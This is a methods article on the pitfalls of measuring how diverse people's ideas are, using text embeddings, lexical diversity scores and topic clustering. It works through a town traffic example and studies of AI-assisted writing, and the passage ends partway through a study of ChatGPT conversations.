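# Pitfalls of measuring the diversity of people's ideas with text embeddings

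## What it means for a population's ideas to converge

Conceptual diversity is how much the ideas that people hold or express differ across a population, regardless of wording. Ideas converge when conceptual diversity falls, either over time or from one condition to another. Psychologists, political scientists, management scholars and computer scientists have tried to detect such convergence, usually in writing. They collect essays, comments, stories or survey answers, use a computer model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and calculate how spread out the lists are. Much of the recent work is about whether people who write with AI end up with ideas more like everyone else's.

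Convergence matters partly because people who think alike tend to make the same mistakes. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, describes a version of this in automated decisions, where a single distortion in an algorithm affects the decisions of every employer or lender that relies on it. Convergence also matters in creative work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write very short stories and offered some of them story ideas from the language model GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to AI ideas as more novel and more useful, but those stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser liken this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits but the range of stories narrows.

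Researchers can't observe ideas directly, and interviewing thousands of people is slow. Large amounts of text already exist, often with dates, so researchers can compare what people wrote before and after an event. In *Text as Data* (2013), a guide for political scientists, Grimmer and Stewart write that the cost of analyzing even moderately sized collections long kept researchers from using them, and that automated methods remove much of that cost. They also warn that the methods are "no substitute for careful thought".

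### Subject, position, style and belief

A text has a subject and usually takes a position on it, such as a claim, a proposal or a solution to a problem. It also has a style, meaning its wording, grammar, tone and format. The writer's own belief may or may not match the position in the text. Any of these four things can become more uniform across a population while the others stay as varied as before.

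Suppose a town asks six residents how to cut traffic.

| Resident | Written answer | What the resident means |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | "Charge drivers a fee to enter the center at rush hour." | A fee on cars at busy times |
| Ben | "Bringing your car downtown when it's jammed should cost you." | A fee on cars at busy times |
| Chloe | "We need better buses." | More frequent buses on the existing routes |
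| Dev | "We need better buses." | New routes to the villages outside town |
| Emil | "To cut traffic, close Mill Street to cars." | Closing the street |
| Farah | "To cut traffic, keep Mill Street open to cars." | Keeping the street open |

Ana and Ben express the same idea in almost entirely different words. Chloe and Dev wrote identical sentences but want different things. Emil and Farah write about the same subject in nearly the same words, but they disagree completely. The six residents produced five distinct texts and five distinct ideas, so counting distinct texts would give the right number of ideas here. That would be luck, because counting Ana and Ben's shared idea twice offsets counting Chloe and Dev's two ideas as one.

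Real data contain all of these cases. For *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Tevet and Berant had crowd workers write sets of replies to questions such as what someone had missed in the first 20 minutes. One set has five ways of saying "not much". Another has five different reactions, from "pretty much everything" to asking why the person even cares. In Tevet and Berant's terms, both sets vary in form, but only the second varies in content.

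The best evidence that people can mean different things by the same words comes from psychology. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 people questions about animals and politicians, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. People who saw the same question twice gave the same answer 88% of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time. From clusters in the answers, the researchers estimated that the population has at least ten to thirty measurably different versions of a common noun's meaning. Participants also overestimated how many others would agree with them. A loose phrase like "better buses" presumably varies in meaning even more than "finch" does.

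A researcher sees only the middle column of the table. Even the right-hand column may not match what the writer believes. Emil may privately doubt that closing Mill Street would help, and recommend it because his neighbors do. Writing tools widen this gap. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which help from a language model influenced the views and judgments people expressed. If an assistant nudges a hundred essays toward one conclusion, the positions in the essays have converged, but the hundred writers may not all hold that conclusion. Someone who reports a loss of conceptual diversity therefore has to say whether they mean the ideas people hold or the ideas they express.

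Stylistic homogenization occurs when texts become more alike in wording, grammar, tone or format, whether or not their ideas do. If all six residents ran their answers through the same editing tool, the answers would read more alike but still contain the same five ideas. Burtch reports a similar pattern in programming contests, where the literal code of entries grew more alike with no comparable change in approach.

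### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model, called the embedding model, assigns to a text. If the list had only two numbers, they would work like map coordinates, and each text would be a point on the map. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers or more, and a person can't interpret any single number on its own. The useful information is in which texts are close together.

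Which texts an embedding model treats as similar depends on the pairs of texts used to train it. Developers typically show the model pairs that belong together, such as a search query and a document that answers it, and adjust the model until it gives matching texts similar numbers and mismatched texts dissimilar ones. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) note in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* that the usual training tasks reward closeness between texts that discuss the same topic or answer a similar query. These tasks don't require that a person who agrees with one text would also agree with a text close to it.

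Researchers usually compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings. This depends only on the angle between two arrows drawn from the center of the map to the texts' points. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0.9 at about 26 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees, 0 at a right angle, and −1 when the arrows point in opposite directions. The group's homogeneity score is the average cosine similarity across the fifteen possible pairs of the six residents. One minus that average is a common measure of embedding dispersion, the spread of the group's embeddings.

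Doshi and Hauser used a closely related score, the similarity of each story to the average of the other stories in its group. Access to one AI idea raised this score by 0.87 points on a scale that runs to 100. The stories by unaided writers covered a range of only 8.1 points, so the increase was about a tenth of that range.

A raw cosine similarity is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) examined answers that language models had written to a shared set of prompts. Answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river or to a thief, had a median of 0.70 to 0.72. A similarity of 0.8 may therefore look alarming, but most of its distance from 0.11 came from answering the same question.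 These results come from machine-written texts and one embedding model, so 0.7 is not a universal baseline. The six residents' texts would still score well above texts on unrelated topics, because all six are about traffic.

Emil and Farah are a harder case. Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil found in *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza* that sentence embeddings group texts by topic well but struggle to separate opposing views on one topic. In an example from Blair and colleagues, the original statement is that something should be legal and that religion has "no place in politics". A version with nearly the same wording but the opposite stance has a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original, while a statement that agrees with the original in other words has 0.82. They built 875 such trios by rewriting real participants' opinions. The best of four embedding models placed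 the agreeing statement closer to the original in 48% of trios, which is about chance, and two of the others did so in less than 10%.

*Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) reports the same weakness in search. The task was to retrieve arguments on a given side of a claim, and 39.7% of the results from the strongest of three models were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training on examples that differed in stance cut this to 2%, so the weakness comes more from what developers train the models to do than from embeddings themselves.

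Cosine similarity does carry some information about agreement. On real deliberation platforms, where people write statements and vote on each other's, Blair and colleagues found that approval was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for the statements most similar to a participant's own than for the least similar. They attribute nearly all of this difference to the fact that people who share a stance often share wording too. Similarity is a useful sign of agreement only when that correlation holds. It doesn't hold in cases like the town example, where an ordinary embedding model may well place Emil nearer to Farah than it places Ana to Ben.

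### Variety within a text and between texts

Suppose the six residents had instead all handed in the same paragraph, recommending a fee, more buses and the closing of Mill Street. Each text would then cover three proposals rather than one, so within-text diversity would be higher. But between-text diversity, the difference between different people's texts, would be zero. This can easily happen when everyone consults the same source, because they all add the same extra points from it to their answers.

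*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2026) measured diversity between texts in fiction. In the study, 285 students wrote 1,000-word stories, first alone and then with ChatGPT under one of three divisions of labor. When the AI supplied the ideas, outline and text and the students only approved or rejected them, the stories as a group were less diverse in both genre and meaning than when students contributed to the ideas and outline. This result doesn't show how varied each story is. Each story could mix several genres and still resemble the others, for example if they all mixed romance, horror and comedy.

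Ecologists have long made a similar distinction between the variety of species at one site, the differences between sites, and the variety of the whole region. Schaeffer and colleagues use it to distinguish the diversity of one language model's answers, the differences between models, and the diversity of the whole pool. The distinction also matters in studies of people, because finding a richer vocabulary within each essay does not show whether the essays differ from one another.

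### Construct validity

Social scientists distinguish between a construct and its operationalization. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) describe a construct as an abstraction that can't be observed directly, such as socioeconomic status, and an operationalization as the procedure used to measure it, such as looking up a person's income. The measure can misrepresent the construct. For example, income understates the status of an artist with a fortune but a small income. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and insist that researchers must support it with argument and evidence, because it is always a matter of degree and never a simple yes or no.

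Several of the aspects apply directly to conceptual diversity. Content validity concerns whether the measure covers the whole construct and nothing else. Researchers can't judge this until they have said whether "ideas" means subjects, positions or beliefs. A measure lacks discriminant validity when it accidentally captures another construct, as an embedding score does if it changes with tone or format. Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same construct, but Jacobs and Wallach caution that agreement with an unvalidated measure gives false reassurance. For example, two embedding models that respond to style in the same way will produce similar results.

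A measurement error distorts a comparison between groups more when the error differs between them. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites, where men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Comparing the average reported heights of men and women therefore gives the wrong difference, whereas it would give the right one if everybody added an inch. Likewise, a score that mistakes some style for ideas would do limited harm in a comparison between groups who write in the same style. But studies of AI-assisted writing compare people who had a tool that alters style with people who did not, so the error could bias their results.

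### From closer texts to more similar minds

In these studies, the texts of one group or period lie closer together than those of another. Many readers conclude that the people in that group or period think more alike. That conclusion requires all of the following to be true.

1. The rise in similarity reflects what the texts contain and does not come from some mechanical property of the score. Text length is the obvious suspect. For *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), the researchers cut the same 20,000 comments to ten words and then to 150, and under one model the homogeneity score went from 0.904 to 0.968.
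2. The same sort of people are answering the same sort of question in both groups. If Ana and Farah move away and two bus enthusiasts replace them, the town's answers draw together although nobody has changed their mind.
3. Closeness between embeddings tracks positions, and the change is more than a shift in subject or style.
4. The rise is large compared with a sensible reference, such as the similarity of texts that answer the same question with different ideas.
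5. The people wrote the texts and meant them. This is less safe than it used to be: Schaeffer and colleagues paid crowd workers for a small sample of human answers and dropped it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

One failure is enough to invalidate the conclusion. Liu (2026), in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, withdrew an earlier finding that discussion on Reddit was becoming more uniform, after readers' questions led to the discovery that text length explained the result. A researcher can also miss real convergence. If all six residents came to support Ana's fee but each argued for it in a different style and with different examples, the score might barely change, and a researcher who looked only at the score would report that the town's ideas were as diverse as before.

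## Computing dispersion and word variety

Researchers measure how alike a set of texts is using either embeddings or the words themselves. Different formulas can give conflicting results for the same texts. Most word-based formulas also measure variety within each text, which is separate from whether different people's texts have become more alike.

### The homogeneity score and the centroid

To calculate the homogeneity score, H, from all the pairs in a group, researchers usually start by rescaling every embedding to a length of 1. This leaves the angles alone, and it means that the cosine of two embeddings is simply their dot product: the product of their first numbers, plus the product of their second numbers, and so on. For n texts with embeddings x₁ to xₙ, the score is

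H = (sum of xᵢ · xⱼ over all i ≠ j) / (n(n − 1)) = (|s|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

where s is the sum of all n embeddings and |s| is its length. The second version is much quicker to compute. Twenty thousand comments form about 200 million pairs, but finding s takes a single pass through the comments. For *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, the researchers used this shortcut to score all 6.06 million comments in their Reddit collection.

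The second version also shows that in a large group, H is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding. Embeddings that point in many directions largely cancel out, which makes the average short. The average is longer, and H higher, when the embeddings have something in common, whether that is an opinion, the question everyone was answering or a habit of writing in bullet points.

Some studies report the mean squared distance to the centroid, D, where the centroid m is the average embedding. This sounds like separate evidence, but for embeddings of length 1 it contains the same information. Expanding the squares gives D = 1 − |m|², and substituting the formula for H gives

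D = (1 − H) × (n − 1)/n

A higher H and a lower D in groups of the same size are therefore the same finding. The identity fails if the embeddings have unequal lengths or if the researcher averages plain distances instead of squared ones.

The factor (n − 1)/n matters when groups differ in size. If H is 1/3, D is 0.53 for a group of five texts and 0.65 for a group of fifty. The larger group would seem more diverse by D alone, even though the average pair is equally similar in both. H avoids this problem because it averages only over pairs of different texts.

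A more serious weakness of both H and D is that they can stay the same when the number of distinct texts falls. Suppose four residents each write something different about traffic, and every pair of texts has a cosine of 1/3. A year later, the four have split into two camps of two. The texts within each camp are identical, and texts from different camps have a cosine of 0. Two of the six pairs now have a cosine of 1 and the other four have a cosine of 0, so the average is still 1/3, and neither H nor D has changed even though the town has gone from four distinct texts to two.

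### The Vendi score and effective rank

In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed a measure that does register this change. They adapted it from ecology, where the effective number of species in a forest is 10 if ten species are equally common, and falls toward 1 as one species takes over. The calculation has three steps.

1. Arrange the cosines of all pairs in a square table K, with one row and one column per text and 1s on the diagonal. Divide every entry by n.
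2. Find the eigenvalues of the result, λ₁ to λₙ. They are never negative and they add up to 1, so they work as shares. Each is the share of the embeddings' total squared length that lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions.
3. Calculate the entropy of these shares, −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, which is high when the shares are even. The Vendi score is the exponential of the entropy.

With non-negative cosines, the Vendi score runs from 1, when all the texts are identical, to n, when every pair of texts has a cosine of 0. For the two identical pairs, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, which gives a score of 2. For the four texts with cosines of 1/3, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives √12, or about 3.46.

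| Four texts | Homogeneity score | Mean squared distance to centroid | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cosines 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 4.00 |
| All cosines 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.50 | 3.46 |
| Two identical pairs, cosine 0 between them | 0.333 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| All cosines 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.225 | 2.18 |

The last row shows why it is risky to read the Vendi score as a count of ideas. Among the answers Schaeffer and colleagues examined, those with different ideas typically had a cosine of 0.7. Four such answers would get a Vendi score of 2.18, barely more than the score for two pairs of duplicates. The homogeneity score easily separates these two groups, so it makes sense to report both scores.

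Friedman and Dieng also point out that average similarity becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If a large collection consists of equal-sized clusters of identical texts, and different clusters have nothing in common, the average dissimilarity is about 0.5 with two clusters, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight. Each doubling of the number of clusters adds less to the average dissimilarity, whereas the Vendi score doubles every time.

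The same thing happens with real text. Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) used *emb-diversity*, a software package for these measures, to score 1,000 lines of news, then mixed in scientific abstracts, GitHub material and YouTube text while keeping the total at 1,000 lines. Adding the fourth source raised the Vendi score by 13%, from 179 to 203, but raised the mean pairwise distance (one minus the homogeneity score) by only 1%, from 0.941 to 0.952. They also compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model meant to capture meaning, the mean pairwise distances were nearly equal (0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models), while the Vendi scores were 89.0 and 83.8. The gap in Vendi scores could be sampling noise, but a researcher who calculated only the distance wouldn't see it.

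The Vendi score depends on sample size because its maximum is n, the number of texts. Fifty completely unrelated texts score 50 and a hundred score 100, as long as the embeddings have at least that many dimensions. To compare groups of different sizes, researchers should draw random samples of equal size from each group, preferably many times.

Friedman and Dieng note that the Vendi score is the effective rank of K. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in it, and the effective rank gives less weight to directions that contribute little. It is the exponential of the entropy of the matrix's singular values, after rescaling them to sum to 1. They credit the idea to a 2007 signal processing paper by Roy and Vetterli.

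A researcher can also calculate effective rank from the table of embeddings itself. The result can differ because the table's singular values are the square roots of K's. For the four texts with cosines of 1/3, effective rank is 3.46 from K, 3.87 from the table, and 3 from the table with the average embedding subtracted. For the two identical pairs, the corresponding values are 2, 2 and 1. Effective ranks from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same kind of matrix.

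### Choosing among dispersion scores

In *Directed Diversity*, Cox, Wang and colleagues (2021) wanted crowd workers to write varied messages encouraging people to exercise. They collected six dispersion measures from several fields and warned that the most common one in their own field, mean pairwise distance, is insensitive to tight clusters. They also tested the measures on simple patterns of dots, and two measures ranked three of these patterns in opposite orders. The mean pairwise distance fell from 0.448 to 0.411 to 0.389, while a score based on each dot's distance to its nearest neighbor rose from 1.60 to 1.68 to 1.93.

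Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, ran a larger comparison of 21 measures. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences that differed in just one respect: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread over the topics, or how unrelated the topics were. They checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. Mean pairwise distance did poorly, and they advise against using it. The Vendi score had an average rank correlation of 0.77 with the correct order. The best measure, graph entropy, reached 0.88.

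This is good evidence about diversity of subject but weaker evidence about diversity of ideas, because the benchmark puts two sentences on one topic in the same category even if they contradict each other, and no human raters judged the sets. The results also depended on the embedding model. With one alternative model, mean pairwise distance measured evenness well but the number of topics poorly.

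Graph entropy can miss the simplest kind of convergence, in which everyone moves closer together. For each text, it divides the distances to all the other texts by their sum and calculates the entropy of the resulting shares, so only relative distances count. If every distance in a population halved, graph entropy would stay the same. In the table, the three groups in which every pair of texts has the same cosine all have a graph entropy of 4.39, whether that cosine is 0, 1/3 or 0.7. Graph entropy can still work well for comparing the topic mix of two collections.

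Most studies can reasonably report both the homogeneity score (H) and the Vendi score, computed on samples of equal size. If H rises and the Vendi score falls, the texts have become more similar overall. If H stays the same while the Vendi score falls, the texts may have gathered into clusters. Neither score shows what the clusters are about, which is one reason to also sort the texts into topics and calculate topic entropy.

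### Word variety within a text

The oldest measure of lexical diversity is the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words in a text (types) divided by the total number of words (tokens). An example on the website Covington Innovations is "A rose is a rose", which has three types and five tokens, for a ratio of 0.6.

The ratio falls as a text gets longer because the writer has to reuse words, as Dev would if he expanded his answer to the town's question one sentence at a time.

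| Text so far | Tokens | Types | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| We need better buses. | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| … We need new routes to the villages. | 11 | 9 | 0.82 |
| … The villages need buses to the center. | 18 | 10 | 0.56 |

Dev's vocabulary has grown and his proposal has become more specific, but his ratio has nearly halved.

In large collections, the type-token ratio falls in a regular pattern as texts get longer. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) derives this pattern from Heaps' law, an empirical rule that vocabulary V grows as a power of text length L, V = αL^β, with β below 1. Dividing by L gives a type-token ratio of αL^(β−1), which shrinks as L grows. Suppose β is 0.8 and the first 100 words of a text include 70 different ones. The ratio is then 0.70 at 100 words, 0.61 at 200, 0.53 at 400 and 0.44 at 1,000. A difference in ratio between a short text and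 a long one therefore mostly reflects their difference in length.

The moving-average type-token ratio, or MATTR, avoids this by using a fixed-size window, often 50 words. The researcher calculates the ratio for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on to the end of the text, and averages the results. MATTR scores calculated with different window sizes aren't comparable.

*Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (Bestgen, 2025) describes MATTR's own weaknesses. The measure ignores any repetition more than a window apart. It also gives less weight to words near the beginning and end of a text, since the first word falls in only one window and a word in the middle falls in many. Bestgen constructed a 200-word text in which 48 words appeared once each and one other word appeared 152 times. MATTR was 0.176 with the 48 words at one end and 0.338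 with them in the middle, though the vocabulary was identical. For an overall score, Bestgen prefers HD-D, the average type-token ratio of all possible samples of a given size from the text, because it gives every word equal weight.

The measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD, instead fixes the type-token ratio and measures how many words it takes to reach it. The researcher tracks the ratio from the first word until it falls to 0.72, counts one segment, and starts again from the next word. Words left over at the end count as a fraction of a segment. MTLD is the number of words divided by the number of segments, averaged over a forward and a backward pass. A 300-word text with five segments in each direction scores 60. MTLD is unreliable for short texts. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates AI programs that play patients with depression, applies it only to conversations with at least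 100 words from the patient.

### News articles in 2018 and 2024

Fitterer, Gangl and Ulbrich (2025), in *Testing English News Articles for Lexical Homogenization*, looked for an effect of language models on published English. They randomly sampled online news from 20 countries, taking 33,020 articles from 2018 and 29,047 from 2024, and removed common function words. Then they calculated MATTR with a 50-word window, MTLD, and an older index called Maas, which is (log N − log V)/(log N)² for a text with N tokens and V types. A lower Maas score means more variety. To see how much the scores vary by chance, they split each year's articles in half and compared the halves.

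| Measure | 2018 | 2024 | Change | Difference between halves of one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATTR | 0.880 | 0.881 | +0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| Maas | 0.0147 | 0.0148 | +0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| MTLD | 214.5 | 254.7 | +40.2 | 5.1 |

Fitterer and colleagues had expected diversity to fall. MTLD rose by 19%, eight times the difference between halves, while MATTR and Maas changed by about as much as chance would produce. They suggest that writing assistants encourage people to replace repeated words, which could raise MTLD without much effect on the other two measures.

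Article length may be another reason. The 2024 articles were longer, averaging 574 words against 508. The researchers dropped articles until the two collections had about the same total number of words, but the individual articles remained as unequal in length as before, at roughly 326 and 286 words after function words were removed. With MTLD scores above 200, a typical article held little more than one complete segment, so the leftover words at the end strongly influenced the score. The measures also detect repetition over different distances. A 50-word MATTR window excludes repetitions that a 200-word MTLD segment includes, so MTLD could rise while MATTR stayed flat if writers in 2024 avoided repeating words from several paragraphs earlier.

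### Essays before and after ChatGPT

In *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers*, Leppänen, Aunimo and colleagues (2025) compared 21,869 essays that students in a free online course on the ethics of AI submitted before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with 22,227 submitted at least a year afterward. The average type-token ratio fell from 0.617 to 0.577, and they concluded that vocabulary within individual essays had become less varied.

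But the essays had also grown by 53%, from an average of 150.5 tokens to 230.1, and the comparison didn't correct for length. Multiplying the average length by the average ratio gives roughly 93 different words per essay before ChatGPT and 133 after. If vocabulary grew with length at the illustrative exponent of 0.8, the extra length alone would have lowered the ratio to 0.567, slightly below the actual figure. Heaps' law is only a rough guide for texts this short, so this doesn't prove that vocabulary was as varied as before, but the drop in the ratio is no evidence of a change. Comparing only the first 100 words of each essay would be a much better test.

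Both studies scored each text separately and averaged the scores, so even with a perfect correction for length, they couldn't show that writers became more like each other. A thousand copies of one article would have the same average MATTR, MTLD and type-token ratio as the original.

Both studies contain some evidence about shared wording. Words that language models favor made up 0.230% of the news text in 2018 and 0.347% in 2024. In the essays, "delve" and "foster" became more than ten times as common. These increases suggest that many writers picked up some of the same words, from the tools or from each other. The increases are small in absolute terms. Even after its rise, "delve" appeared about once in 35,000 tokens. Leppänen and colleagues also ran topic models on two assignments that gave students a lot of freedom and found no meaningful change in what students discussed.

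### Shared wording across texts

Researchers can also use word counts to compare texts with one another, for example by pooling all the texts in a group and counting distinct n-grams, which are sequences of n words. The score is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. The town's six original answers contain 40 two-word sequences, of which 33 are different, for a score of 0.825. All seven repeats come from the two pairs who meant different things. Chloe and Dev wrote the same sentence, and Emil and Farah wrote nearly identical sentences. Ana and Ben, who agree, have no two-word sequence in common. The score also falls as the pool gets bigger, for the same reason as the type-token ratio, so the groups need equal numbers of texts and words.

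The other common method is TF-IDF cosine, which represents each text as a list with one number for every word in the collection. To get each number, the researcher multiplies how often the word occurs in that text by the logarithm of a ratio, the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the word. Words found in fewer texts therefore count for more. The researcher then compares the lists by cosine, as with embeddings, and can average over all pairs. In the town, the cosine is 1 for Chloe and Dev, 0.63 for Emil and Farah, and 0 for Ana and Ben. "Car" and "cars" count as unrelated words unless the researcher first reduces them to a common form.

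The weighting can also hide convergence when a researcher calculates the weights separately for each group or period. If everyone in town starts writing about a "congestion charge", the total number of texts divided by the number containing each of those words is 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so both words drop out of the comparison. Calculating the weights once, from all the texts in the study, keeps the new phrase in the comparison as long as some of the earlier texts lack it. Many software packages add a constant so that the weight never reaches zero, but a word that everyone uses still gets the lowest weight.

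## Grouping texts into topics

Sorting texts into topics shows what people are writing about and gives results that are easy to explain, such as that residents used to raise four subjects and now raise two. But the number of topics found depends heavily on the researcher's choices and on how many texts there are.

### From texts to an effective number of topics

The procedure usually has five steps.

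1. Represent the texts. Most researchers now embed them. An older option is a topic model, which treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together.
2. Cluster the embeddings. The k-means algorithm needs to know the number of clusters in advance. Hierarchical methods build a tree in which small clusters join into larger ones. Density-based methods look for crowded regions and leave isolated texts without a cluster.
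3. Choose how finely to cut, by setting the number of clusters or the level of the tree.
4. Count the share of texts in each topic, separately for each group or period.
5. Calculate the topic entropy, −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of texts in topic k. Its exponential is the effective number of topics.

Researchers should do the first three steps once, on all the texts together. If they run k-means separately on two years of texts and request ten clusters each time, both years will have ten topics, even if the second year's texts cover half as wide a range of ideas. Dropping isolated texts removes the most unusual ideas, and putting them all in one "other" topic treats the texts that differ most as if they were alike.

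The effective number is the exponential of the entropy, as in the Vendi score. Four equally common topics have an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms) and an effective number of 4. If the researcher merges them into two equal topics, the entropy drops to 0.69 and the effective number to 2, even though the texts are the same. The six residents who answered the town's question about traffic could have almost any score between 1 and 5, depending on how the researcher groups their answers.

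| Cut | Topics | Entropy | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarsest | Traffic (6 texts) | 0 | 1.00 |
| Coarse | Cars (4), buses (2) | 0.64 | 1.89 |
| Fine | Fee (2), buses (2), Mill Street (2) | 1.10 | 3.00 |
| By what each resident means | Fee (2), and one each for Chloe, Dev, Emil and Farah | 1.56 | 4.76 |

No clustering of the written answers could produce the last row, because Chloe and Dev wrote the same sentence.

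The cut can change whether diversity appears to rise or fall, as well as the level of the score. Suppose that 100 residents answer in each of two years. In the first year, 50 want a fee on cars and 50 want better buses. In the second year, 40 want the fee, 30 want to close Mill Street and 30 want better buses. With three topics, the effective number rises from 2.00 to 2.97. With two topics, cars (the fee and the street closure) and buses, it falls from 2.00 to 1.84. Both results are correct, because residents made three different proposals instead of two, but 70 of them rather than 50 proposed something about cars.

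The same problem arises when a language model sorts the texts. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (2026), a model judges which pairs of machine-written scientific hypotheses describe the same mechanism, and the number of distinct groups may vary with the rule for what counts as the same. Usually no single level of detail is right, so researchers should choose one that fits their question before looking at the results, and also report a coarser and a finer grouping.

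### Small samples

Entropy calculated from a sample is too low on average, because some topics don't appear in the sample and chance makes others look more common than they are. If four topics are equally common and a researcher draws four texts, all four topics appear only 9% of the time, and the average effective number of topics is 2.6.

The error is still large in samples of a more realistic size. A hundred texts drawn from 100 equally common topics will miss about 37 of the topics, and the average entropy corresponds to an effective number of about 57. With 1,000 texts, the effective number is about 95. A standard correction, named after Miller and Madow, adds (topics seen − 1)/(2 × number of texts) to the entropy. With 100 texts, this raises the effective number only to about 77, because the correction doesn't fully account for the topics that didn't appear.

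So a group with fewer texts tends to look less diverse. Drawing equal samples from each group removes most of this bias but can still understate a real difference, because the sample from the more diverse group misses more topics. With 100 texts each, a population with 100 equal topics would seem about six times as diverse as one with 10, rather than ten times.

### Unstable clusters and clusters of style

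Many clustering methods start from random positions, as do some of the methods researchers use to compress embeddings beforehand, so two runs on the same texts can produce different clusters. Suppose that 60 texts are about fees, 20 about buses and 20 about bike lanes, and the researcher requests two clusters. One run might merge buses with bike lanes, which gives a 60–40 split and an effective number of 1.96. Another might merge bike lanes with fees, which gives an 80–20 split and an effective number of 1.65. A fall of this size between two years could therefore come from the random start alone. Researchers can check by repeating the clustering with perhaps 20 different starts and calculating the change between years within each run. If the effective number rises in some runs and falls in others, the results don't support a claim that diversity changed.

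Even stable clusters may not correspond to topics, because the algorithm groups whatever texts the embedding model places close together, and these may share a format or tone instead. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives an example from a study of fitness products. Two people's suggestions to eat more fruit, worded differently, had a cosine similarity of only 0.37. A language model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions included sensors, tracking and an app. An algorithm that joined texts with a similarity above 0.6 would combine the two products and separate the two fruit suggestions.

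A style cluster can raise or lower the effective number. Suppose 100 essays are spread evenly over four subjects, and those written with an AI assistant share a format distinctive enough to form their own cluster. If 20 writers use the assistant, five from each subject, there are five equal clusters and the effective number rises from 4 to 5. With 50 such writers it is back to 4, and with 80 it is 2.2, although the essays still cover the same four subjects equally. Reading a dozen texts from each cluster will usually reveal a style cluster, as will checking whether one group of writers supplies nearly all of a cluster.

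### What topic entropy leaves out

Topic entropy treats every pair of topics as equally different. A town that splits evenly between bus fares and school lunches has an effective number of 2, and so does one that splits evenly between bus fares and bus routes. If residents switch from writing about school lunches to writing about bus routes, their subjects become more similar but the entropy stays the same. The homogeneity score would probably rise, which is a good reason to report both measures.

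Topic entropy also ignores disagreement within a topic. Any grouping by subject puts Emil and Farah together. If Farah adopted Emil's view, the town would have one fewer position but the same topic entropy. A debate in which everyone ends up agreeing can therefore look as diverse at the end as at the start. To detect such convergence, a researcher has to classify positions as well as subjects.

### A year of ChatGPT conversations

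Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, used topics to test whether ChatGPT was narrowing its users' ideas. They suspected a feedback loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, repeat them to users, and train on what those users write. If so, diversity should fall over time, and fall faster after a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

The data came from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year through a separate website. Four months of GPT-4 conversations are missing. Many conversations came from software that used the site as a free source of text, so the researchers removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others.

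A language model then listed the concepts that each conversation mentioned or implied, as short English phrases. In an example from its instructions, a user asks what "reality shifting" is and whether any government has studied it. The explicit concepts are "reality shifting" and "government", and the related ones include "conspiracy theory" and "spirituality". The researchers embedded all 5,446,744 concepts and clustered them into a tree, with specific concepts at the bottom and a single cluster containing everything at the top. Most of their tests use only the concepts they call value-laden, which are the 2.5% that another model judged most related to morality, politics or religion.

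Reducing each message to concepts before clustering removes much of its style, which is an advantage over embedding whole messages. But it also removes the position the message takes on a subject. A person who wants arguments for the death penalty and a person who wants arguments against it may both contribute the concept "death penalty". The study therefore measures the diversity of subjects in people's requests rather than the diversity of their beliefs.

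Qiu and colleagues calculated several scores from the tree.

- Topic entropy, where a topic is the largest cluster that contains no more than 1% of all concepts.
- Jaccard distance, which compares the sets of topics in two conversations. It is the share of their combined topics that only one of them contains. A conversation about fees and buses and another about buses and bike lanes have three topics between them and share one, so the distance is 2/3. The score is the average over all pairs of conversations.
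- Lineage diversity, their main measure, which takes account of how closely related two concepts are in the tree.
- Depth diversity, an earlier attempt at the same thing, which they kept as a check.

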